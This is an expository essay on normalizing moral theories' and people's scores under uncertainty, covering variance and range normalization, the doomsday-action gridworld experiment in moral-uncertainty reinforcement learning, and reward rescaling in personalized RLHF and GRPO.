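Total utilitarianism measures a world's value by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism measures it by the mean. Suppose the two assign the same value to any world with one inhabitant. In a world of eight billion people, raising everyone's wellbeing by one point is then worth eight billion units on the total view and one unit on the average view. The total view would determine the choice in nearly every case where they disagree, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If we assume instead that they assign the same value to any world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view would determine the choice in nearly all of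 these cases.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want to avoid both results. Their principle of equal say requires that theories with equal credence have equal influence over decisions. They acknowledge the objection that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory that implies little is at stake should be represented that way. This objection doesn't apply to people, so equal say is easier to defend for them than for theories, the paper's main subject. They distinguish the claim that two people's stakes really are equal from the claim that fairness requires treating them as equal, for instance to limit the influence of a "utility monster" with enormously strong preferences. A third possible aim is to find a workable common scale when there is no fact about how the stakes compare.

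### Extreme options and clustered options

Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli argued that range normalization is arbitrary, because other rules look just as even-handed. Sen's alternative amounts to equalizing the distance from the worst option to the mean, and Sepielli's equalizes the distance from the mean to the best. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that we can test whether such rules give people equal say. Suppose one person gives 99 responses a score of 1 and one response a 0, while another gives 99 responses a 0 and one response a 1. Their scores are mirror images, so neither person should get more weight. But the distance from the mean to the best is 0.01 for the first person and 0.99 for the second, so Sepielli's rule gives the first person 99 times as much weight as the second, and Sen's does the reverse. Normalizing by the range or the standard deviation gives both people equal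 weight.

The paper argues against the range by comparing "bipolar" theories, which put nearly all options into two clusters, with "outlier" theories, which put most options close together and a few very far away. Suppose a person with a bipolar theory gives 50 of 100 responses a score of 0 and the other 50 a score of 1. A second person, with an outlier theory, gives one response 0, one response 1, 49 responses 0.49 and 49 responses 0.51. In a typical disagreement, the first person has 1 point at stake and the second has 0.02 points. The last column below shows how much more the first person's side counts in such a disagreement.

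| What the normalization equalizes | Bipolar person | Outlier person | Bipolar advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.071 | 7 to 1 |
| Mean absolute difference between two options | 0.5 | 0.029 | 3 to 1 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.5 | 0.020 | 2 to 1 |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues introduce the methods in the last three rows. All three reduce the advantage that range normalization gives the bipolar person, and variance normalization reduces it least. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they have no clear intuition about which of the three handles such cases best.

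In their most vivid case, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism in which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. After range normalization, the lie covers the absolutist theory's whole range. If her family has four members, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving them covers only one five-billionth of the utilitarian range. Sophie must therefore tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%. They call this incredible.

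Under variance normalization, Sophie should lie only if the extreme outcomes are rare enough. Suppose half of all options break an absolute rule, so that the absolutist theory's standard deviation is half the gap between a permitted and a forbidden act. Sophie should then lie if the utilitarian standard deviation is below about 198 lives. Because the standard deviation is calculated from squared distances, outcomes involving ten billion lives raise it above that figure if they make up more than about four in every ten quadrillion options. The paper describes the extreme outcomes as unlikely, but its argument works only if they are extraordinarily unlikely. Whether variance normalization passes this test therefore depends on how often each option comes up, which the example doesn't specify.

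### Distance from indifference

In the first formal argument for variance, a person's scores are a point in space, with one axis for each option. People who give every option the same score have no influence on the decision, and their points form a straight line. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose measuring a person's influence by the distance from their point to this line. Giving everyone equal influence then means rescaling their scores until the distances are equal.

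With Euclidean distance, every option has the person's mean score at the nearest point on the line, so the distance is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean. For n options, this is √n times the standard deviation, because the standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum by n before taking the root. The paper incorrectly says that the two are equal. In its two-option example, a theory that gives the options scores of −4 and 1 is about 3.54 from the line and has a standard deviation of 2.5.

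The factor √n makes no difference when everyone scores the same set of options, because it is the same for everyone. It matters when we combine sets of different sizes. Suppose Eva's standard deviation is 1 in decisions with 8 options and 2 in decisions with 64, while Finn's are 2 and 1, respectively, and both kinds of decision are equally common. Their average standard deviations are both 1.5, but Eva's average distance is 9.4 and Finn's is 6.8, so equalizing distances would give Finn about 38% more weight than Eva. Someone who takes the geometric argument literally should therefore count larger sets more heavily than an average of standard deviations does.

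The result also depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the absolute differences on each axis, the nearest indifferent point gives every option the median score, and equal distances mean equal mean absolute deviation from the median. If we take only the largest difference on any axis, the nearest point lies halfway between the best and worst scores, and the distance is half the range. For Ben, who scores A, B and D at 0, 1 and −3, and Ana, who scores them at 10, 0 and 5, the three distances are:

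| How distance is measured | Ben's nearest indifferent score | Ben's distance | Ana's distance | One Ben point in Ana points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −0.67 | 2.94 | 7.07 | 2.4 |
| Sum of differences | 0 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Largest difference | −1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |

So the argument can also support range normalization, which the paper rejects because of Sophie's case. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer Euclidean distance because it is the only distance in this family that treats all directions alike, though they concede that this preference is partly a matter of mathematical taste. But each axis stands for a separate option, and it isn't clear why a direction that mixes several options' scores should be treated like an axis.

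### What a little more weight is worth

The second argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election if all the ways that others could vote are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine adding a tiny amount of credence p to a theory and ask how likely this is to change the decision. If the theory scores option A above option B by d, the extra credence improves A's position relative to B by about pd, so it changes the result only if A was behind by less than that. If all narrow margins are about equally likely, doubling d doubles the chance of changing the result. Giving every theory the same chance therefore means scaling the theories' scores so that the mean absolute difference between options is the same for each theory.

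But a theory can have more at stake in some decisions than in others. For a utilitarian, deciding whether to let a million people die matters far more than deciding whether to prick someone with a pin. The expected benefit is therefore the chance of changing the result multiplied by the size of the improvement, which is again d, so it is proportional to d². The average squared difference between two randomly chosen options is twice the variance, so equalizing the expected benefit means equalizing the variance.

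This seems circular, because comparing the benefits already requires a common unit. The paper resolves this by using the same normalization to make decisions and to measure benefits. Doubling a theory's scores then doubles both its chance of changing a decision and the measured improvement, which quadruples the expected benefit. So only one scale gives a theory the same expected benefit as the others. The paper favours this version of voting power over the one that ignores the size of the improvement, and it favours variance overall because it is the only method that both formal arguments can support.

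The theorem says how much each option counts. If q(a) is the probability that option a is available in a decision, the normalization must equalize

Σₐ,ᵦ q(a) q(b) (c(a) − c(b))²

across theories, where the sum runs over all pairs of options a and b. The reference set is therefore every option that might ever be available, with more weight on those that come up often. The product q(a)q(b) appears because the proof assumes that whether one option is available tells us nothing about which others are. Without this assumption, the same derivation would weight each pair by how often both options are available together, with an adjustment for the size of the menu.

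Responses to prompts break this assumption. We never have to choose between an answer to a question about cooking and an answer to a question about abortion. Suppose someone scores two answers to the cooking question 0 and 1, and two answers to the abortion question 100 and 101. The standard deviation is 0.5 within each question but about 50 if we pool all four answers. Pooling would cut the person's weight to a hundredth because of the gap between the two questions, even though no decision could involve that gap.

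### One decision at a time

In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart made the best-known proposal for normalizing within each decision. In each situation, his rule treats every theory's best available option as equally right and every theory's worst as equally wrong, unless a theory ranks all the options equally. This is the menu rule with theories in place of people. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) quotes Lockhart's defence of his rule as a principle of fair competition, like counting every qualified voter's vote equally, however strongly they feel.

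In 2013, Sepielli objected that the proposal cannot represent a decision as more important on one theory than on another, and that it compares the same two theories differently in different situations. Tarsney explains in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that, because of this inconsistency, the rule can require someone to knowingly choose a course of action worse than an available alternative according to every theory they take seriously.

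Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that a related problem affects every narrow normalization, whether it uses the range, the variance or another measure of spread. Their proof uses three theories, R, S and T, which score three options as follows:

| | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

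With only two options, dividing each theory's values by their spread makes the gap between the options the same size for every theory. The option favored by theories with more total credence therefore wins, as in a majority vote.

In a choice between A and B, R and T favour B, which wins 0.7 to 0.3. In a choice between B and C, R and S favour C, which also wins 0.7 to 0.3. In a choice between C and A, S and T favour A, which wins 0.6 to 0.4. The method's recommendations therefore form a cycle. Someone who follows them and will pay a little for each improvement could start with A, pay to exchange it for B, pay again for C, and pay a third time to get A back. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the cycle against narrow normalization but don't consider it decisive.

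Narrow normalization also violates menu independence. When A, B and C are all available, every theory has the same spread, and the credence-weighted totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so C wins. If B becomes unavailable, A wins over C.

Broad normalization avoids the cycle because each theory keeps the same scale in every decision. If A, B and C are equally common, all three theories have the same spread, and the totals stay at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 whichever options are available. C then beats A even when they are the only two options. S and T together have more credence than R, but C's lead over A under R is two points, while A's lead over C under S and T is only one point each.

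### Across all decisions

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider stakes a more important reason for broad normalization than cycles. Whether to tell a lie may matter little under utilitarianism but a great deal under Kantianism. Narrow normalization of that choice gives both theories the same gap between lying and not lying.

Narrow normalization can leave everyone worse off than broad normalization. Suppose Eva and Finn disagree about two decisions. Eva loses 10 points if the first goes against her and 1 point if the second does, while Finn loses 1 and 10. Narrow normalization gives a tie in each decision, and if a coin toss breaks the ties, each of them loses 5.5 points on average. Broad normalization gives them equal weight over the pair, so Eva wins the first decision, Finn wins the second, and each loses only 1 point. Both do better by their own standards, which we can tell without comparing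 Eva's points with Finn's.

The paper's preferred broad method takes the variance within each set of options the decision-maker might face, then averages those variances, weighted by how likely each set is. In the cooking and abortion example, this gives a standard deviation of 0.5, because the gap between questions isn't counted. Pooling all the options gives 50. Both methods compute one spread per person across all prompts, so a developer who decides on broad normalization still has to choose between them.

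Sepielli suggested, without endorsing it, that we give the best conceivable option the same value under every moral theory, and do likewise for the worst. As Tarsney notes, this fails for most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their outcomes and usually set no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Under total utilitarianism, for example, adding another happy person always makes a world better, so no conceivable option is the best.

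Variance normalization works for some unbounded theories, because a set of options with no best or worst member can still have a finite variance if extreme values are rare enough. For example, if the possible values are 2, 4, 8 and so on, the variance is finite when options become eight times rarer with each doubling in value, but infinite when they become only four times rarer.

Broad normalization is also much harder to apply. To place an option on a common scale, we need to know roughly where it falls among all the options that might come up, and usually we don't. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want a criterion for which decision is correct, and they treat what procedure people should follow as a separate question. The difficulty matters more for a developer, who needs a procedure.

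### A fixed prior over options

Averaging over possible decisions requires a probability for each one. If we took these probabilities from the decision-maker's current beliefs, the obvious source, they would change with new information and with each decision. The scale on which we compare two theories would then change too, even if we had learned nothing about either theory.

The example of Ana and Ben shows why this causes trouble. Under variance normalization, one of Ben's points is worth about 4.1 of Ana's as long as option D has a 10% chance of coming up, and 10 of Ana's if D can never come up. Suppose a planner must make a one-off choice between X, which gives Ana 6 points, and Y, which gives Ben 1. Choosing X rules out D forever. Before the choice, X looks better by 6 to 4.1. Once the planner has chosen X, D is impossible, so Y looks better by 10 to 6. The planner can foresee this regret,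 but choosing Y would lead to regret too, because D would remain possible and X would still look better.

To prevent such problems of dynamic choice, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the probabilities from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, meaning the credences the person would start from before considering any evidence. Because this prior never changes, the comparison between theories doesn't change either. For Bayesians who allow people to start from different priors, a person's prior would be a psychological fact, while for those who think rationality constrains the starting point, it would depend partly on what the person ought to believe.

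When the method compares people, each of them may have a different prior. The paper's reply is that combining preferences requires a single set of probabilities anyway. If people disagree about how likely things are, a group can't always have coherent preferences and also respect its members' unanimous preferences. Someone therefore has to choose a common prior, but this argument doesn't determine which one. The choice affects everyone's weight, since a prior that makes D common lowers Ben's. The equivalent for a developer would be to fix the distribution of prompts and responses before training, because a model's responses change as it learns.

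### A book that prefers the narrow form

*Moral Uncertainty* appeared the same year as the published paper and shares two of its authors. It repeats both arguments for variance but tentatively prefers narrow normalization, largely because people can use it. We can usually get a rough idea of the options in front of us, but we have hardly any idea where they rank among all possible options.

MacAskill and colleagues answer Sepielli by applying the method only to theories whose scores have no true common unit. If there is no fact about which theory has more at stake in a decision, the method can't get that fact wrong, and using a different scale in the next decision doesn't contradict anything. This reply deals with the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't remove Eva and Finn's losses under narrow normalization, because those losses don't depend on any common unit.

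MacAskill and colleagues also concede that removing a losing option can change the winner, and they consider two reasons to worry about this. The first is exploitation through repeated exchanges. They doubt that arguments from exploitation work, and cite a defence of cyclic preferences by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The second is tactical voting, which they dismiss because a theory can't misrepresent its own ranking.

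People can misrepresent their preferences. Suppose four people have preferences R, three have S and three have T, and all three options are available. C is winning, but the three people with preferences T like it least. If they claim to like A as much as B, A's total rises from 0.9 to 1.2 and A beats C. A also wins under variance normalization. Broad normalization is open to the same kind of false report, so this doesn't decide between the two forms. But the book's reason for setting tactical voting aside no longer applies when people replace theories.

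### Plans that are worse on every theory

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) develops the problem with narrow normalization into a more general objection. In the example, someone has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a new argument that will support one of them. Afterwards they will have, say, 60% credence in the favoured theory and 40% in the other. They will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other.

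With only two options, variance normalization is a majority vote, so it selects the risky option whichever theory the argument favours. Before the person reads the argument, if the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it and a 40% chance that it won't. The expected value of following variance normalization is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the safe option gives 4. The calculation for the second theory is the same, so variance normalization does worse on both. Two groups who take turns being in the majority can also both end up worse off, if the majority gains one point from each decision and the minority loses three.

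Broad normalization avoids this result if it covers both possible decisions. The theories then have equal spreads, and the safe option wins because a 40% chance of losing three points outweighs a 60% chance of gaining one. But by the time of the choice, one of the two decisions can no longer arise, and Gustafsson finds it implausible that unreachable options should still affect what to do. He argues that any method that avoids comparing theories' units must either let unreachable options matter or sometimes follow a plan that is worse on every theory. As with IIA and menu independence, no such method can meet both requirements.

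Gustafsson also rejects the fixed prior. He doubts that what a conscientious person should do now could depend on probabilities they held in the past, and he cites Pivato's complaint that MacAskill and colleagues neither motivate nor justify their weighting of options. The complaint has some merit. The weighting makes the variance finite and determines how much each theory counts, but the arguments for equal say don't establish which weighting to use.

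### Stakes that normalization removes

Another objection is to giving views equal say at all. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a belief system inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski* that mainly teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should put far more effort into helping others than into bowling. Normalization gives the two views equal say, and Baker concludes that it makes decisions entirely insensitive to differences in moral stakes.

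That conclusion is too strong for broad normalization, which still lets Dudeism treat some decisions as more important than others. But broad normalization does remove any difference in how much the two views have at stake overall. Similarly, it would give the same weight to someone who is mildly interested in everything and someone who cares intensely about everything, if their preferences had the same pattern. MacAskill and colleagues could reply that without a common unit there is no fact about which view has more at stake, but Baker's example appeals to the intuition that there sometimes is such a fact.

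Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes sensitivity to stakes and domination by extreme theories as inseparable. A method that responds to large differences in score will also let an improbable theory determine the choice if its differences are large enough. Makins measures how much the decision-maker would want each option if a given theory were true, taking self-interest into account as well as morality, rather than normalizing the theories' scores. These measurements share a unit because they all come from one person's desires. The solution therefore can't be applied to several people's rewards unless a planner substitutes their own view of how much each person's satisfaction matters.

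## A reinforcement learning agent swayed by an option it never takes

Broad variance normalization requires knowing how often each set of options comes up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take these frequencies from a fixed prior, so that the weights don't shift with the decision-maker's situation. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built agents that take the frequencies from their own behaviour. One experiment gave an agent an extra action that would harm a large number of people. The agent never took it, but in many cases adding it changed which of the two original options the agent chose.

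### Trolley problems on a grid

The experiments use the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In Ecoffet and Lehman's version, the trolley and the agent move on a small grid. At each time step the trolley moves one square to the right, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto another track and hits one bystander. Otherwise it hits X people.

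Two moral theories score the outcomes. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. The other theory is deontological, meaning it judges actions by rules. It counts only harm the agent actively causes, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. Each theory has a credence, which could come from a designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected.

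Multiplying all the deontological scores by 10 strongly affected what the agent did when it added up the raw scores weighted by credence, but had no effect under variance normalization.

### Variance voting over a sequence of actions

The value of an action in reinforcement learning includes what happens afterwards. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total score that theory i expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, the rule by which it picks actions. If there are k actions and μᵢ(s) is their mean value in state s, the variance for theory i is

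σᵢ² = E over states s of [ (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))² ].

This is the variance across actions within a state, averaged over the states that the agent meets under its own policy. In each state the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i. Ecoffet and Lehman call this variance voting. They derive it by giving every theory the same budget of votes for a whole episode (one run of the task), charging the square of each vote, and requiring the votes to be a shifted and stretched copy of the theory's Q-values. The cheapest shift subtracts the mean in each state. Spending the whole budget then means dividing by the square root of the average variance. The derivation assumes that the sequence of states is fixed, which isn't true of an agent whose votes decide where it goes next.

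So the policy helps set the weights used to choose it, because it determines which states go into the average and also affects the Q-values. In another of the gridworlds, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but first it has to lie to a guard. Lying has a high utilitarian value only if the agent will go on to push the man. When Ecoffet and Lehman calculated each theory's values as if that theory would control every later step, the agent often lied and then didn't push, which is worse than doing nothing under the deontological theory and no better under the utilitarian one. They therefore calculate the values using the action the compromise policy actually takes next.

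### The doomsday action

The doomsday experiment adds a third option to the original problem, with these scores:

| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories rank doomsday last. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents with and without it, drawing X between 1 and 10 in each episode, and then mapped each agent's choices for 300 values of X and 300 ways of dividing credence between the theories. The agent trained without doomsday switches in a large part of the map, but the agent trained with it does nothing in much of that area. Each map comes from a single training run, and the maps don't measure the size of the change.

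A simplified version gives an idea of the size. Suppose the agent makes a single choice directly between the outcomes, and X is 10.

| | Without doomsday | With doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian standard deviation | 4.5 | 138.9 |
| Deontological standard deviation | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Utilitarian lead for switching (9 points), normalized | 2 | 0.065 |
| Deontological lead for doing nothing (1 point), normalized | 2 | 0.222 |
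| Utilitarian credence above which the agent switches | 0.50 | 0.77 |

An agent with 0.6 credence in utilitarianism therefore switches if doomsday is impossible and lets ten people be hit if it is possible. The possibility of doomsday multiplies the utilitarian standard deviation by about 31 and the deontological one by 9, so utilitarianism loses more weight. Range normalization gives almost the same threshold.

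The direction of the change depends on the deontological score of −10 for doomsday. If that score were about −33, both standard deviations would grow by the same factor and the threshold would stay at 0.5. An even lower score would make the agent more willing to switch. We can't determine from the trolley problem which score is right.

The simplified version leaves out the averaging over states. With only two options and one state, the threshold is 0.5 whatever X is, because variance normalization then amounts to a majority vote. In the experiment, each theory has a single spread, calculated across episodes with different values of X, so the agent switches more readily when more people are in danger. If we keep the single choice but average the variances over X from 1 to 10, adding doomsday raises the threshold at X = 10 from 0.37 to 0.78, a bigger increase than in the table.

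Averaging also spreads the effect to decisions in which doomsday isn't available. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the choice with X = 10, and doomsday is available in one case out of a hundred. The threshold is then about 0.71 in all hundred cases, including the 99 where the agent can only switch or do nothing.

Ecoffet and Lehman describe their result as a violation of IIA, but the condition they define concerns adding an available action, which is menu independence. They also suggest that the violation may be unavoidable, since Arrow's theorem rules out combining this condition with Pareto without a dictator. But Arrow's theorem also needs IIA proper, and the setting rule satisfies Pareto and menu independence by giving up IIA. An agent could do the same by fixing its scales in advance, with doomsday always included. It would then behave the same whether or not the button existed, but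 its threshold would be 0.77 even in a world where nobody could cause doomsday.

### Deleting dominated actions

Deleting doomsday before calculating the variances works in this example, because both theories rank it last. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that it works in general, because doomsday would have to be included again if a third theory ranked it highly, however little credence that theory had.

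In the simplified version, if utilitarianism has 60% credence and deontology 40%, the agent switches once doomsday is deleted. But if one percentage point moves from deontology to a theory that assigns 1 to doomsday and 0 to the other two options, doomsday is no longer dominated. The standard deviations return to 138.9 and 4.5, and the agent does nothing. This happens even though the new theory ranks switching and doing nothing equally, and deontology, the only theory that ranks doing nothing above switching, has less credence than before. Normalizing over the Pareto frontier has the same weakness.

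Ecoffet and Lehman also mention counting only actions that the current policy takes, but leave this to future work. Taken literally, this would fail for their own agent, which always takes the same action in a given state, so the spread within every state would be zero for every theory. The scores would then be normalized only by the small constant that they add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. That constant is the same for all theories, so the agent would be back to adding raw scores.

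### Weights that never settle

Letting the policy choose the reference set can also prevent training from ending. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example with two theories of equal credence. The agent first goes left or right. Going left is worth 100 points on the second theory and 0 on the first, and going right is the reverse. Each path then leads to another decision, in which both theories prefer the same action, but this decision still contributes to the spreads. On the left, the two actions differ by 4 points on the first theory and 20 on the second, and on the right these differences are swapped.

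If the agent goes left, the average variances are 1,252 for the first theory and 1,300 for the second, so the first theory, which favours going right, gets slightly more weight. Once the agent goes right, the variances swap and the second theory, which favours going left, gets more weight. The policy therefore alternates forever, which a fixed prior would prevent.

A policy that goes each way half the time would give both theories a variance of 1,276, and the two directions would tie. Ecoffet and Lehman outline a training method that could learn such a mixed policy and expect it to converge, but they didn't test it. The variances converged in the experiments they ran.

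### Nash voting

The paper's other method, Nash voting, uses votes instead of normalized scores. Each theory gets an equal budget for the episode and its own neural network, which learns to spend the budget on votes for or against actions to get the best result for that theory. Larger votes use up more of the budget. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total.

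Lehman and Ecoffet's conference slides, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give an example in which the agent has 20% credence in one moral theory and 80% in another. The first theory votes 1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching, which uses 3 units of its voting budget. The second votes −0.5 and 1, which uses 1.5. Weighted by credence, the votes total −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches, and both theories have less budget left for later decisions.

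Adding doomsday made no difference to the Nash-voting agent, plausibly because no theory votes for doomsday, so none has to spend votes against it. But letting theories vote tactically also makes the method insensitive to stakes. In a single trolley problem, each theory spends all its votes on its favourite option, and the theory with more credence wins whether X is 2 or 10. Ecoffet and Lehman found some sensitivity when an episode contained two trolley problems and the agent didn't know the second X in advance, since a theory could then gain by saving votes.

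Nash voting also failed to compromise. In a variant with three options, pushing the large man scores −1 on utilitarianism and −4 on deontology, switching hits two people and scores −2 and −1, and doing nothing scores −X and 0. Apart from small training artefacts, Nash voting chose only pushing or doing nothing, the highest-scoring options under each theory. Variance voting chose switching when credences were fairly close. In a one-choice calculation with X = 10, it does so for any utilitarian credence between 0.23 and 0.88. Nash voting compromised occasionally if the networks had trained without information about which theory they would face.

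Some Nash-voting runs never reached a stable result, and for those Ecoffet and Lehman selected the map that looked most representative. They speculate, without proof, that Nash voting satisfies their version of IIA but not Pareto. Its success in the doomsday test is also less impressive than it looks, because its choice in a single decision depends only on which theory has more credence.

### What later researchers did instead

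Later researchers have mostly looked for other ways to combine theories. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work up to January 2024 and found that teams very rarely shared test settings. The teams usually compared a new method with agents that had no ethics rather than with other ethical methods. That makes it hard to say how common the doomsday problem is outside this one grid.

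Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, instead assume that the theories already share a scale. They rank each action by the credence-weighted median of its scores, or by a mean that leaves out the extremes. An action's median doesn't depend on which other actions are available, so doomsday can't affect the choice between the other two. With the median, however, a theory with more than half the credence decides every choice, as Szabo and colleagues acknowledge. The approach also assumes the common scale that normalization was meant to supply.

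Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, vary the credences themselves from action to action. They argue that a firefighting robot should give utilitarianism less credence for an action whose long-term effects it can't reliably predict. The agent may then choose an action that every theory ranks below another. Suppose one theory scores action a at 10 and b at 9, and a second scores them at 2 and 1. If the credences in the two theories are 0.1 and 0.9 for a, but 0.9 and 0.1 for b, then a totals 2.8 and b totals 8.2. Szabo and Modgil see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't think it is necessarily a defect.

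*MORAL* (Peschl et al., 2022) learns a reward function from each expert's demonstrations and divides it by the total reward that a policy imitating that expert earns. The reference set is in effect that policy's behavior, so a disastrous action that the expert avoids has little influence on the scale. However, adding a constant to every reward changes the total, even though it may leave the expert's preferences the same. This matters less here than it would in variance voting, because *MORAL* learns the final weights from further comparisons and uses the division mainly to keep that learning stable.

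*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira et al., 2025) replaces credences with a ranking of theories and compares actions by argument. An action is open to criticism if it violates a theory that another action would have been less likely to violate. Doomsday violates both theories, so it gives no grounds for criticizing any other action, though a more attractive new action could give such grounds.

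Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, have a language model judge the available actions from five moral perspectives, then combine the judgements into a reward. They compared four ways of combining the judgements. Their own method, which reduces the influence of perspectives that conflict with the rest, did best on most of the ethical sub-goals. The set of actions stayed the same throughout each task, so the comparison doesn't show which of the four methods would resist being swayed by an added option.

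Language-model training offers a closer parallel to the doomsday result. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated RLHF on synthetic preferences over two alternatives, B and R, and the trained policy almost always chose B, the majority's favourite. When a third alternative, G, was added, the trained policy almost always chose R. The simulation used a single reward model and didn't normalize individual rewards, so an extra option can reverse a choice even without normalization. The paper's preferred method, which looks for a lottery that no other lottery beats by majority, chose B both times. An extra option can still change this method's choice when majorities form a cycle. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, all by the same margin, the method gives each a one-third chance, but without z it always chooses x.

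## Personalized training: rescaling each user's rewards by group or by history

A model can learn to answer each user differently, based on a description of the user or a few of their past choices. Users then no longer compete over a single response. But all their rewards train the same model, so a user whose rewards run into the hundreds can still dominate the training. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this.

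### Dividing by a mean, by a maximum, or using win probabilities

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method of this kind. One network compresses a few of a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers, z, and a reward model uses z to score any situation s for that user. When Poddar, Wan and colleagues trained a single policy on the rewards for many values of z, they found that the learned rewards differed vastly in scale between users.

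The paper illustrates the problem with a user who prefers one situation to another. Rewards of 100 and 50 fit that choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. Because the difference is 50 in both cases, the example shows that a constant can be added to the rewards, but it doesn't show that their unit is unknown. The different units probably arose because the simulated users always preferred the situation closer to their goal. When choices are perfectly consistent, the Bradley–Terry model fits them better the larger the reward differences become, so the scale depends on when training stops.

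Poddar and colleagues compared three remedies in a simulated maze where users want the agent to go to different places. The first divided each user's rewards by their mean over a sample of situations. The second divided them by the maximum reward in the dataset. The third replaced the reward for a situation with the average probability that the user would prefer that situation to each of 1,000 others drawn from the dataset, and it gave the highest success rate. Dividing by the mean was "catastrophic", which they attribute to highly biased reward estimates.

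We can see why from the formula. Comparisons don't determine the constant in a user's rewards, but the mean depends on it. Here are Ben's rewards for A, B and D again, with different constants added:

| Constant added | Ben's rewards for A, B, D | Mean | Rewards divided by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, −3 | −0.67 | 0, −1.5, 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7, 1.7, −2.3 | 0.03 | 21, 51, −69 |
| 7 | 7, 8, 4 | 6.33 | 1.11, 1.26, 0.63 |

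With no constant added, the division turns D, Ben's worst option, into his best. With 0.7 added, it makes his rewards enormous.

The maximum also depends on the constant. If it is one number for all users, as the description suggests, dividing by it cannot change the size of one user's rewards relative to another's. Dividing by the maximum still did about as well as using win probabilities in a second task, where a robot arm moves a box. Ben's range and standard deviation are the same in every row of the table, but Poddar and colleagues did not test range or variance normalization, so their result is not evidence against either method.

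Win probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so the constant cancels. No user's score can exceed 1, which limits large rewards but doesn't enlarge small ones. If A, B and D are the comparison set, the win probabilities of Ben's best and worst options differ by 0.55. If his rewards were a tenth as large, the difference would be only 0.10.

### A running history for each cluster of users

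Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple proposed Personalized GRPO in March 2026. They sort users into clusters and keep a running mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of all the rewards that cluster p has given so far. The advantage of response j is then

Ãⱼ = (rⱼ − μ_p) / σ_p.

To compare this with standard GRPO, write μ_G and σ_G for the mean and standard deviation of the group sampled for one prompt. Split the numerator into (rⱼ − μ_G) + (μ_G − μ_p), then multiply and divide the first part by σ_G:

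Ãⱼ = (σ_G/σ_p) × (rⱼ − μ_G)/σ_G + (μ_G − μ_p)/σ_p.

The fraction (rⱼ − μ_G)/σ_G is the ordinary GRPO advantage. Personalized GRPO multiplies it by σ_G/σ_p and adds a term that is the same for every response in the group. Wang and colleagues say that the two methods coincide when μ_G equals μ_p, but by their formula σ_G must also equal σ_p.

The factor σ_G/σ_p changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose σ_p is 0.2, and the rewards for the responses to two prompts have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.3. Under GRPO, a response one standard deviation above its group's mean gets an advantage of 1 on either prompt. Under Personalized GRPO, leaving aside the added term, it gets 0.1 on the first prompt and 1.5 on the second, so the second counts 15 times as much.

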